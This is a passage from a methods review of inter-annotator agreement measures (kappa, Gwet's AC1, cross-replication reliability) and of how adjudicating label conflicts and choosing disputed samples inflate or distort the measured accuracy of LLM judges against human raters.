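Some researchers prefer a measure that is less sensitive to rare labels. James describes one, Gwet's AC1. With two labels, it estimates chance agreement, A<sub>e</sub>, as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the pooled share of either label. For the medical experts, this gives 0.20 instead of 0.80, so AC1 is 0.76.

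The same 114 pairs of labels thus produce either 0.05 or 0.76. I don't think the higher figure shows that the labels are reliable. It is high because the experts often agreed that there was an error, which was likely anyway given that they found errors in most passages in this pool. Percent agreement is enough to show that a second expert would usually confirm a reported error. Alpha is more informative about whether experts can pick out the acceptable passages among the disputed ones, and these experts gave almost no evidence that they can.

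### Agreement between two groups

Experts who agree with each other may still disagree with fact checkers. *Cross-replication reliability*, or xRR, measures how far a member of one group agrees with a member of another, beyond chance. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, define it as

κ<sub>x</sub> = 1 − d<sub>o</sub>(X,Y) / d<sub>e</sub>(X,Y)

The observed disagreement d<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement over all pairs of labels for the same item, with one label from group X and one from group Y. The expected disagreement d<sub>e</sub> is also averaged over pairs with one label from each group, but the two labels can come from any two items. If each group supplies one label per item, xRR equals Cohen's kappa.

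Wong and colleagues measured cross-replication reliability (xRR), the agreement between two groups of raters, on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. The raters were in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For contentment, kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but xRR between the two cities was −0.03, so raters agreed with others in their own city but not with those in the other. For sadness, kappa was about 0.52 within both Mexico City and Budapest, and xRR between them was 0.47, so raters agreed almost as much across the two cities as within them.

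A low xRR doesn't always mean that two groups see things differently, since it will also be low if each group is inconsistent within itself. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the geometric mean of the two groups' internal agreement:

normalised κ<sub>x</sub> = κ<sub>x</sub> / √(κ<sub>X</sub> × κ<sub>Y</sub>)

For awe, xRR between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but kappa within each city was also low, at 0.12, so the normalised value was 0.69. The two cities had fairly similar opinions on average, and most of the disagreement was between individuals.

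In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical experts and fact checkers agreed 73% of the time, with an xRR of 0.18. Experts reported errors in about 84% of passages and fact checkers in about 75%, so they would agree about 67% of the time by chance. Only the expert reported an error in 18% of passages, and only the fact checker did in 9%. The experts' third step probably accounts for some of the 18%, since they had reported errors in only 65% of their first judgements.

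The xRR of 0.18 is higher than the alpha within either group, but according to Wong and colleagues, agreement between groups should not exceed the higher of the two groups' internal agreement. The normalised value would be about 2, although a perfect match should give 1. This is probably because the two alphas are imprecise, since they come from 114 and 203 passages while the xRR uses all 834. If both true alphas are nearer 0.2, the contradiction disappears. Experts would then disagree with fact checkers about as much as with each other, with little sign of the sort of split that Wong and colleagues found for contentment.

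The first-pass annotators agreed with the medical experts on only 27% of the pool, with an xRR near zero. This low agreement partly reflects how the passages were selected. Nearly half were in the pool because GPT-5 had reported an error that every annotator had missed or rejected. Whenever the expert sided with GPT-5 on one of these passages, the annotators were bound to disagree with the expert.

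### Estimating kappa for QAGS-C and SummEval

Atasoy and colleagues report that their two adjudicators agreed on 87.8% of the QAGS-C conflicts (36 of 41) and 83% of the SummEval conflicts (83 of 100) before discussion. They don't report a chance-corrected figure or how often each adjudicator used each label, but they do report that 82.9% of the final labels for QAGS-C and 73% for SummEval were "inconsistent". The kappa values below assume that both adjudicators used the labels at these rates in their first decisions.

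| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed agreement | 0.878 | 0.830 |
| Expected agreement | 0.829² + 0.171² = 0.717 | 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.606 |
| Kappa | 0.161 / 0.283 = 0.57 | 0.224 / 0.394 = 0.57 |

QAGS-C has the higher percent agreement, but its labels were also more lopsided, and the two effects cancel out.

The estimates depend on the assumption about label rates, but their possible range can be calculated. If the texts on which the adjudicators agreed at first kept those labels, only the disputed texts can make the first-round rates differ from the final ones. If all 5 disputed QAGS-C texts ended up "inconsistent", the adjudicators must have used that label less often at first (77% of the time), and kappa would be 0.66. If all 5 ended up "consistent", they must have used "inconsistent" more often at first (89%), and kappa would be 0.38. The same reasoning gives a range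 from 0.44 to 0.63 for SummEval. The upper parts of these ranges seem more likely, because discussions about factual consistency often end with one person finding an error that the other missed.

Even an exact kappa wouldn't measure how well two independent readers agree, because both adjudicators had seen the same original label and the same reasons from the two models.

### Agreement after discussion

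In the study by Nahum and colleagues, the two experts agreed on 75.7% of 222 texts before discussion, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.486. After discussion, they agreed on 93.2%, with a kappa of 0.851, and the number of disagreements fell from 54 to 15. The study's published rates imply only 182 conflicts, so some of the 222 texts must have come from elsewhere.

The kappa of 0.486 measures how well two people agree when each has only the text and the guidelines, while the 0.851 mostly reflects how many disagreements they settled. If they had settled 39 of the 54 disputed texts by flipping coins instead of talking, agreement would again be 93.2% and kappa would be about 0.85. The labels would be no better, and another pair of experts flipping coins would reach different ones.

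The experts probably corrected many oversights, so their final labels may well be more accurate than their first ones. But the rise in kappa isn't evidence of this, because kappa rises just as much when experts change their labels out of deference as when good arguments persuade them. The same problem affects the SummEval experts, who revised their scores after seeing one another's.

A fairer test would use two pairs of experts. Each pair would discuss its disagreements separately, and researchers would then use xRR to compare the two pairs' final labels. The pairs should agree with each other more after discussion than before if discussion helps people find what is in the text, but no more than before if it only lets the more insistent person win. The test would still miss any misreading that all four experts share, because, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers with the same prejudice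 can agree completely and both be wrong.

Researchers could also give an adjudicator some of the same texts again a month later. Two people can disagree because they have different standards or because each is inconsistent, and researchers can't tell which from a single round of labels. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three model judges three times each on the same summaries with the same prompt, and alpha between runs of the same model ranged from 0.33 to 0.79. They note that existing benchmarks have no comparable figures for their human annotators. If an adjudicator often contradicts their own earlier decisions, discussing standards with a colleague will achieve little until the guidelines are clearer.

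### How precise the figures are

Agreement figures from small sets of conflicts are very uncertain. Cecil and Freedman calculated 95% intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing random samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the figure each time. With 10,000 samples, the interval ran from 73% to 88% for the medical experts' agreement and from −0.12 to 0.27 for their alpha.

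The alpha interval is wide because alpha depends heavily on the two passages that both experts cleared. About 13% of random samples would contain neither of them, and alpha would then be negative. If both experts had cleared six passages instead of two, with the same 22 disagreements, alpha would have been 0.24. The data are consistent with the experts agreeing no better than chance or modestly better. They are also not enough to show that the experts agreed less than the fact checkers, whose alpha of 0.15 lies well inside the experts' interval.

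For a quick estimate with two raters, the standard error of kappa is roughly

√(A<sub>o</sub>(1 − A<sub>o</sub>) / N) / (1 − A<sub>e</sub>)

where N is the number of texts. For the adjudicators of Atasoy and colleagues, it gives a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.92 on QAGS-C and 0.38 to 0.76 on SummEval, on top of the uncertainty about their label rates. With 41 texts, kappa can hardly distinguish poor agreement from excellent agreement.

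All these intervals describe how agreement might vary if the same raters judged other texts. They don't cover the effect of using other raters, which may matter more. When Wong and colleagues' raters looked for contemplation in the same videos, kappa was 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur. Resampling the Mexico City data would not have revealed this difference. Nahum and colleagues and Atasoy and colleagues each relied on two of their own researchers, so their figures are weak evidence of how another pair would have done, however many texts those two reviewed.

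### Whether any value is good enough

Researchers often judge a coefficient by a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. It calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Others use a single cut-off, but they differ on its value. Wong and colleagues describe 0.6 as the typical requirement, Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67, and Haldar and Hockenmaier use 0.8. James notes that such thresholds aren't universally accepted.

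A universal threshold isn't defensible, because the coefficient depends on much more than the quality of the raters. The medical experts' 0.05 counts as "slight" agreement, but 114 easy passages could have made it "substantial", and switching to AC1 would have done the same. Talking to each other raised agreement among Nahum and colleagues' experts from "moderate" to "almost perfect". Artstein and Poesio report that the choice between individual and pooled label frequencies can be enough to put the same data above or below 0.67. A strict cut-off also gives researchers a reason to avoid ambiguous texts, or to write guidelines that are easy to follow but don't capture what the labels are meant to measure.

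A threshold for percent agreement is even worse, because the same percentage can correspond to very different values of kappa. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims, and the researchers considered this enough to let one person label each remaining claim. That agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.76 if the labels were evenly split, but only about 0.32 if nine in ten claims had the same label. With only 49 claims, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 76% and 94%.

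Comparisons on the same texts are easier to defend. Wong and colleagues suggest having a trusted group relabel a random part of the dataset, then checking whether the original raters agree among themselves about as well as the trusted group does and whether the normalised xRR between the groups is close to 1. If specialists reach only 0.4 on a set of ambiguous summaries, it makes little sense to reject other adjudicators for failing to reach 0.6. Researchers can test new guidelines in a similar way, by giving the same conflicts to fresh adjudicators and seeing whether the coefficient rises.

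The level of agreement needed also depends on what the labels are for. Agreement of 81% may be enough to estimate roughly how common errors are in a pool, but it isn't enough to rank two models whose scores differ by two points if the ranking depends on labels that a second adjudicator might reverse.

Whatever coefficient researchers choose, they should also publish how often both adjudicators chose each label and how often they disagreed. Readers can calculate every two-rater measure discussed here from those counts except Cohen's kappa, which also requires each adjudicator's totals. Cecil and Freedman published such counts, but Atasoy and colleagues published only the percentages, so their kappa remains an estimate.

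## How adjudicated labels change model scores

After adjudicators settle the conflicts, researchers can rescore the same model outputs against the new labels. Scores usually rise, partly because of how the texts were chosen for review. That part of the rise would happen even if the adjudicators decided badly.

### One judge

Suppose a task has two possible labels, and adjudicators review only the texts on which one model judge contradicts the original label. The judge's original accuracy, A, is the share of texts on which it matches that label, so the conflicts make up the remaining 1 − A. When adjudicators overturn a label, the new label has to be the judge's, because there is no third option. If p is the overturn rate, the judge's new accuracy is

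A′ = A + (1 − A)p

A judge that scores 0.80 against the original labels and has an overturn rate of 0.50 scores 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90 after adjudication. With an overturn rate of zero, its score stays at 0.80. The score can't fall, because nobody reviews the texts on which the judge matched the original label.

Its true accuracy may be lower than the new score. If a share s of the labels that the judge matched are wrong, and the adjudicators decided every conflict correctly, its true accuracy is

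A(1 − s) + (1 − A)p

If 5% of the matched labels are wrong, the judge's accuracy in the example is 0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86, not 0.90. If more than 12.5% are wrong, even the original score of 0.80 is too high.

When there are more than two labels, a judge's score may not rise when adjudicators overturn a label, because they may choose one that the judge didn't give either. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that an earlier model failed to classify. Of the pictures taken from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. Yet when Guo scored models against the objects that people had found in each picture, the best model's accuracy changed by only 1.0 point, and the top ten models moved by at most two places in the ranking. One likely reason is that ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a model that rejects a wrong label can easily name another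 wrong one.

### Two judges

A second judge brings in conflicts on texts where the first judge had matched the original label. If adjudicators overturn one of those labels, the first judge loses a point. Its new accuracy is

A′ = A + g − l

Here g is the share of all texts on which adjudicators replaced the original label with the judge's, and l is the share on which they replaced a label that the judge had matched. Suppose a judge matches 80 of 100 labels, and adjudicators side with it on 5 of its 20 conflicts, so g is 5%. A second judge contradicts 15 of the 80 matched labels, and adjudicators side with it on 12, so l is 12%. The first judge's score falls from 80% to 80 + 5 − 12 = 73%. In the study by Atasoy and colleagues, adjudicators replaced labels that GPT-5 Mini had matched on six QAGS-C summaries, but the model gained more matches than it lost.

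### The JEV adjudication

*JEV-as-a-Judge* compares JEV, a model that returns a label and probabilities without an explanation, with GPT-6, which costs 277 times as much per judgement. The study tested whether the measured gap between them came from the judges or from faulty labels, using 990 items from three benchmarks. In RewardBench and JudgeBench, a judge picks the better of two responses, and JudgeBench focuses on difficult questions with objectively correct answers. In HaluEval, a judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer.

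They adjudicated 183 of these items. Exactly one judge contradicted the benchmark's label on 108 of them, and both judges did on 55. Both judges matched the label on the other 20, which were a control sample.

One researcher labelled all 183 items blind, not even knowing which group an item belonged to. A program had shuffled the order of the paired responses. For each pair, the researcher could choose either response or one of the three indecisive labels. For HaluEval items, the options were "supported", "hallucinated" and "cannot determine". The researcher could use reference works, calculators and code, but no language models.

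Claude Fable 5.1, which replaced the planned second human reviewer, agreed with the first reviewer on 93% of the HaluEval items and 84% of the JudgeBench items. It agreed on only 58% of the RewardBench items (kappa = 0.29), so the RewardBench decisions are the least certain.

| Final human decision | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **One judge contradicted the label** | 29 | 69 | 10 |
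| Sided with GPT-6 | 17 | 57 | 8 |
| Sided with JEV | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Indecisive | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| **Both judges contradicted the label** | 14 | 15 | 26 |
| Sided with the judges | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Sided with the label | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Indecisive | 5 | 10 | 1 |

On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was the better judge. The human reviewer sided with it on 57 of the 69 disputes and with JEV on one. Among disputes about reasoning, coding and maths, where the reviewer could often check an answer by working it out or running code, GPT-6 won all 43 that were decided for one side.

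On HaluEval, the labels were a bigger problem than the judges. Human adjudicators sided with the judges on 24 of the 26 items that both had supposedly missed. In 23 of those 24, the benchmark labeled the answer "hallucinated" although the evidence supported it. Guo found a similar pattern in ImageNet, where 11.1% of all labels were wrong, compared with 61% of the labels on pictures that all 66 models in one group misclassified.

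The researchers then replaced the benchmark's label wherever the human decision was decisive. The original RewardBench scores below are calculated from other published figures.

| Benchmark | Items | JEV's accuracy | GPT-6's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 400 | 92.2% → 93.0% | 93.5% → 95.2% |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 78.6% → 78.6% | 93.1% → 93.7% |
| HaluEval | 240 | 87.5% → 95.8% | 86.7% → 98.3% |

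The HaluEval scores show the effect of a second judge. JEV disagreed with 30 of the 240 original labels, and the human adjudicators agreed with JEV on 24 of them. If they had reviewed only JEV's conflicts, its accuracy would have risen from 87.5% to 97.5%. But GPT-6 disagreed with six labels that JEV had matched, and the adjudicators overturned four of those, which left JEV at 95.8%. GPT-6 gained those four items as well as the 24, and moved from slightly behind JEV to 2.5 points ahead. On JudgeBench, JEV gained one item and lost one, so its score didn't change.

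The corrections also changed which judge had the better Brier score on HaluEval, from JEV to GPT-6. The Brier score is the squared distance between a judge's probabilities and the labels, so lower is better. JEV's score fell from 0.176 to 0.062, and GPT-6's fell from 0.245 to 0.032.

### How indecisive labels affect the scores

Of the 36 indecisive labels, 23 were on JudgeBench items, including two control items, and only one was on a HaluEval item. Adjudicators presumably find it easier to say whether evidence supports a short answer than to choose between two long responses that may both be right or both be wrong.

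The corrected accuracies above use the benchmark's label for these items. The FDA suggests another option for medical test results that are neither positive nor negative, which is to count them as positive, then as negative, and report both outcomes. The published JudgeBench counts allow a similar calculation.

| Treatment of the 23 indecisive items | JEV | GPT-6 | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
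| Keep the benchmark's label | 78.6% | 93.7% | 15.1 |
| Count both judges as right | 82.6% | 98.6% | 16.0 |
| Count both judges as wrong | 76.0% | 92.0% | 16.0 |
| Leave the items out | 81.3% | 98.5% | 17.1 |

Each judge's score varies by more than 6 points, but the gap between the scores varies by only 2. With two possible labels, the gap depends only on items the judges labeled differently, and on each of those items one judge conflicts with the annotator. Reviewing every conflict therefore covers all of those items, so it can show which judge is better without showing how accurate either one is.

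The control sample was too small to establish the accuracy of the 827 labels that both judges matched. Human adjudication confirmed 18 of the 20 control labels, was inconclusive on the other two and overturned none. By the rule of three, up to about 15% of the 827 labels could still be wrong. Correcting any such errors would lower both judges' scores equally.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* lists several limitations. The study was not a random audit of the benchmarks, and the reviewers belonged to the research team. An author who had already seen the overall results settled the first reviewer's 39 disagreements with Claude. Claude may also make the same mistakes as the models under study. The researchers therefore treat the corrected accuracies as a check on how much the labels matter, not as new official scores.

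### One medical judge, three sets of labels

Accuracy is a poor measure when errors are rare, because a judge that never reports an error is still right most of the time. Cecil and Freedman therefore scored GPT-5's judgments of the chatbots' medical answers by precision (the share of its reported errors that the reference labels confirm) and recall (the share of errors in the reference labels that it reported).

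The study used three sets of reference labels. The first contained only the passages on which all the annotators had agreed. The second added the medical experts' decisions to that set, and the third added the fact checkers' decisions instead.

| Reference labels | Passages | GPT-5's precision | GPT-5's recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators agreed | 1,339 | 2% | 83% |
| With medical experts' decisions | 1,730 | 90% | 71% |
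| With fact checkers' decisions | 1,688 | 90% | 80% |

The same GPT-5 output was scored against all three sets of labels. The first set makes GPT-5 look like a judge that raises false alarms almost constantly, while the other two make it look rather good.

GPT-5's 2% precision was almost unavoidable, mainly because it was rare for several annotators to find the same error. They had unanimously reported an error in only 6 of the 1,339 passages, and GPT-5 found 5 of those. A precision of 2% means it reported errors in at least 200 passages, so finding the sixth would have raised its precision to 3% at most.

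By the adjudicators' standard, most of GPT-5's error reports were correct. It reported errors in 592 of the 834 adjudicated passages, and the medical experts confirmed about 530 of these. In their final step, some experts had to assume that GPT-5's comments were correct, which surely raised that total. But the fact checkers relied on published evidence, and GPT-5's precision was also 90% by their labels, so the experts' deference to GPT-5 probably isn't the main reason they confirmed so many of its reports.

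The annotators had the opposite weakness. By the medical experts' labels, an individual annotator's precision was 87% but recall was only 21%.

Cecil and Freedman repeated the procedure on 124 conflicts from MedExpert, another dataset of chatbots' medical answers. Medical experts sided with GPT-5 in 51 of the 65 cases (78%) where it marked an error that the dataset's labels did not, but in only 27 of the 59 (46%) where the labels marked an error that GPT-5 did not. The overturn rate can therefore depend heavily on which side marked the error, and reviewing only one kind of conflict would give a misleading picture of the labels. Cecil and Freedman used a broader definition of an error than MedExpert's annotators had, so some of the 51 errors the experts confirmed may not count as errors under the original instructions.

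### Why contributing judges have an advantage

When a judge helps to choose the texts for adjudication, people review each of its disagreements with the annotators and may change the label to match the judge's. But if a new judge reports an error in a passage that nobody had flagged before, the reference label is still "no error", and the report counts as a false alarm even if it is right.

An invented example shows how this can give two equally good judges different scores. A dataset of 1,000 texts has 100 wrong labels. Both judges are right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The first judge contradicts 90 of the wrong labels, and adjudicators correct them. It makes the same mistake as the annotators on the other 10 texts, so it is marked right on those and scores 91.0%. The second judge is scored later, against the corrected labels. It is right about 9 of those 10 texts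 but is marked wrong because it contradicts their labels, so it scores 89.2%.

To test for this advantage, Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt, and Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times. None of these runs was used to choose the passages. The table shows the median for each group of nine.

| Judge | Precision (experts) | Recall (experts) | Precision (fact checkers) | Recall (fact checkers) |
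| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original GPT-5 run | 90% | 71% | 90% | 80% |
| New GPT-5 runs | 82% | 67% | 81% | 74% |
| Gemini runs | 83% | 59% | 81% | 65% |

Comparing the old and new GPT-5 runs is most useful because they used the same model and prompt. By the experts' labels, the nine new runs had precisions between 81% and 83%, so chance variation is very unlikely to explain the original run's 90%. The difference of about 8 points is a fairly direct measure of the advantage that adjudication gave the original run. It also suggests that many of the new runs' apparent false alarms are real errors. The reference labels leave 18% of the new runs' reports unconfirmed, but that share would fall to 10% if adjudicators reviewed those reports and the new runs proved as precise as the original.

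It is harder to say whether GPT-5 is better than Gemini. The new GPT-5 runs had higher recall, but Cecil and Freedman point out that they may repeat errors the original run found, many of which adjudicators had already confirmed. A model can therefore benefit from its own earlier run. GPT-4's rise to first place in the study by Nahum and colleagues has the same problem, since GPT-4 had helped select the conflicts. But this advantage doesn't explain why GPT-5 and Gemini found so many more errors than the annotators, because the annotators had also contributed to the pool. Every new run had a recall of at least 58%, compared with about 20% for an individual annotator.

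Researchers who evaluate search engines usually judge only the documents that the participating systems retrieve, a method called *pooling*, and treat all others as irrelevant. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) measured how much this penalizes systems outside the pool. They had a language model judge everything that 11 systems retrieved from four collections. Then they took one family of systems at a time and treated the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant. This put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order across the four collections. Ten of these errors were in a collection about COVID-19 and eight in one about finance. A collection of general questions had none, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to greater overlap between the documents that different systems retrieved there.

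The penalty can be small even for new systems that are very different. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) reports that TREC-8, a pooled collection that predates neural search systems, scored those systems fairly. Its pool drew on a diverse set of systems, and most of the relevant documents found by only one search came from searches that involved people. A pool of conflicts from one model and a few annotators is much narrower, so a new judge is more likely to find errors outside it.

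### Fairer scores

The most direct remedy is to adjudicate the new judge's conflicts as well. Nelson and colleagues do the equivalent for search by judging only the documents that a new system adds. This removed all 19 ranking errors, but that result was guaranteed because they had defined an error as a departure from the ranking with every document judged. With adjudicated labels, researchers also have to rescore the earlier judges, since the new judge's conflicts can expose mistakes that the earlier judges shared with the annotators.

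Researchers also need to review a control sample of the texts on which every judge agrees with the original label, however many conflicts they review. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a statistical method to flag suspicious benchmark items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. If the method flagged a tenth of a benchmark at these rates, the unflagged items would still include a quarter of all the mislabelled or subjective ones.

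Researchers can compute a corrected score from a random audit if they know every label's chance of selection. The chances can differ, because they can count a label that had a one-in-eight chance as eight labels.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle to decide which labels an expert should check next. The method predicts corrections from the checks already made, then favours groups of labels whose corrections would be most informative about the final score. If the predictions are poor, the expert has to check more labels, but the estimate remains unbiased. On 33,403 records of animals in Kenya, the method typically needed 603 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee.

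Lin and colleagues choose which labels to check by how much each check could change the score, because some label errors can affect it far more than others. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species to the record, whereas confusing two common species changes little. In the Kenyan data, the experts' corrections reduced the biodiversity score from 8.16 to 4.94. Similarly, in the medical study, a few missed errors among thousands of acceptable passages would barely change a judge's accuracy but could greatly change its precision.

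Researchers should also publish scores under both the original and the corrected labels, as Guo recommends. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) does this for MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. On the same 887 questions, four models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% under the original labels, and all four scored substantially higher under the recomputed ones. Physicians also worked out 50 of the answers independently to check both sets of labels. The researchers concluded that the lower scores Anthropic had published for its own models probably came from the original labels. Anyone comparing those scores with newer ones could mistake a change in the labels for an improvement in the models.

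## Comparing a model judge with humans on disputed samples

A model judge's score against reference labels doesn't show whether a person would have done better, so researchers often compare how well the judge agrees with the combined human label and how well the humans agree with each other. On the samples that people dispute most, the judge's agreement is often higher, but much of this apparent lead comes from how researchers make the comparison. The lead makes the judge look like a better guide to human opinion than any one human, and so a good candidate to settle those samples.

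In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared Claude 3 Sonnet with human annotators on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that each have labels from five annotators. On pairs where at most three annotators chose the same label, the annotators' agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.04, while the model's agreement with their majority label was 0.37. On pairs where all five annotators agreed, the figures were 1.00 for the humans and 0.83 for the model. Elangovan and colleagues called the model's apparent success on disputed samples an illusion, since even random labels can seem to do better than humans there. For example, if two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, they agree 0% of the time, but a coin flip matches each of them half the time.

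### Two sources of a false lead

Suppose three people and a model judge label texts as consistent or inconsistent, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The judge is as accurate as each person, so a fair comparison should show no gap.

| Texts | Share of texts | Two people agree | Judge agrees with one person | Judge agrees with the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
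| All | 100% | 68% | 68% | 74% |
| People unanimous | 52% | 100% | 79% | 79% |
| People split two to one | 48% | 33% | 56% | 68% |

Combining labels accounts for the gap between 68% and 74% in the top row. The majority label is right 89.6% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two people make the same mistake. This makes it easier to match than one person's label. The median of several ratings is also easier to match, since one odd rating barely changes it.

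Selecting texts on which people disagree has a larger effect. When three people split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is 33% however good the people are. The selection doesn't use the judge's labels, so the judge's agreement falls much less. Even when compared with individual people instead of the majority, the judge agrees with them 56% of the time, while people agree with each other 33% of the time.

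Selecting texts on which the annotators were unanimous puts the judge at a disadvantage, because human agreement on them is 100% by construction. The MNLI figures therefore probably overstate both the model's shortfall on unanimous pairs and its lead on disputed ones.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) used real data to measure the effect of combining labels. Five model judges and three human raters scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer did what the question required, the judges' correlation with a single rater averaged 0.418, below the raters' 0.474 with each other. The judges' correlation with the mean of all three raters was higher, at 0.519, but this isn't directly comparable with 0.474, which measures agreement between single raters. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges and a left-out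 rater with the same two remaining raters, the left-out rater had the higher correlation, at roughly 0.55 to the judges' 0.49.

### Holding out each human

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested whether judges keep their lead in a fairer comparison. They reanalysed three software-engineering benchmarks, using the judge each original study had found best. In the first, raters had scored summaries of code for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. In the second, they had scored commit messages, which are programmers' notes on a code change, for how well the messages explain what changed and why. The third concerned the readability of code.

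| Benchmark | Samples | Ratings per sample | Judge | A sample is disputed if | Share disputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code summaries | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo | all three ratings differ | 3% to 12% |
| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 | ratings differ by 2 points or more | 45% to 50% |
| Code readability | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large | fewer than three ratings match the median | 7% |

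He and colleagues also had a high-agreement group and a partial-agreement group for each benchmark. Within each group, they calculated two gaps:

raw gap = α<sub>humans</sub> − α<sub>judge</sub>

matched gap = α<sub>held-out</sub> − α<sub>judge</sub>

Here α<sub>judge</sub> is the judge's agreement with the median of all the human ratings, and α<sub>humans</sub> is the raters' agreement with each other. For α<sub>held-out</sub>, He and colleagues paired each rater's ratings with the median of the other raters' ratings and computed one alpha over all the pairs. A negative gap means the judge's alpha is higher.

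For example, if six raters give a message 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, the judge is compared with the median of all six ratings, which is 2.5. The rater who gave it a 4 is compared with the median of the other five, which is 2. Both comparisons use a median, although the judge's is based on one more rating.

Matching does little when there are only three raters, because the median of two ratings isn't much steadier than a single rating. It also doesn't remove the selection effect, since the held-out person's rating helped decide whether the sample was disputed. He and colleagues therefore added two controls.

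The *split-panel control* divides six raters into two groups of three. One group's ratings determine which samples are disputed, and the other's provide both the human baseline and the judge's target. He et al. averaged the results over all 20 ways to choose the first group.

The other control replaces the model judge with one of the human raters. The remaining raters determine which samples are disputed and supply both the baseline and the target. If the rater acting as judge also seems to beat the others on disputed samples, a model's lead on such samples is not evidence of better judgement.

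### What remained of the judges' leads

The table shows the results for disputed samples, excluding conciseness and fluency. Because of rounding, a gap may differ by 0.01 from the difference between the figures beside it.

| Disputed samples | Number | Humans with each other | Held-out human | Judge | Raw gap | Matched gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content adequacy, Java | 23 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.42 | −0.43 |
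| Content adequacy, Python | 68 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.41 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Commit messages, "what" | 180 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.15 | +0.09 | +0.20 |
| Commit messages, "why" | 200 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 | −0.24 | −0.06 |
| Readability | 9 | −0.02 | −0.40 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.48 |

Most of GPT-4's lead on the "why" of commit messages came from the easier target. Matching reduced the lead from 0.24 to a statistically insignificant 0.06, and the split-panel control reduced it to 0.03. In another check, the other five raters determined which messages were disputed, and GPT-4 and the held-out person were both scored against those raters' median. The person led by 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.03 behind to 0.12 ahead. There is no good evidence of a difference in either direction.

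GPT-4-turbo's lead on content adequacy barely changed after matching, as might be expected with three raters. But by this measure, an ordinary human rater looked even more "superhuman" than the model. When put in the judge's place, the human led the other two raters by 0.48 on the Java summaries and 0.39 on the Python ones, while GPT-4-turbo led the same two raters on the same summaries by only 0.26 and 0.30.

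The nine disputed readability samples are too few to support any conclusion.

The same check also changes the results for samples on which people agreed. When the held-out person had no part in selecting those samples, human agreement fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", but GPT-4 was still significantly worse. For readability, Mistral Large's shortfall on the high-agreement group fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

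### Newer judges

He and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with the original studies' prompts. The next table covers all samples, disputed or not, so selection by disagreement does not affect its figures. Every column of figures after the first shows a judge's agreement with the human median.

| Criterion | Held-out human | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
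| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Content adequacy, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit messages, "what" | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
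| Commit messages, "why" | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The held-out human is ahead of every judge on every criterion, though Mistral Large's shortfall on readability isn't statistically significant. The raw comparison would have put Mistral Large ahead on readability, because the nine raters' agreement with each other was only 0.23.

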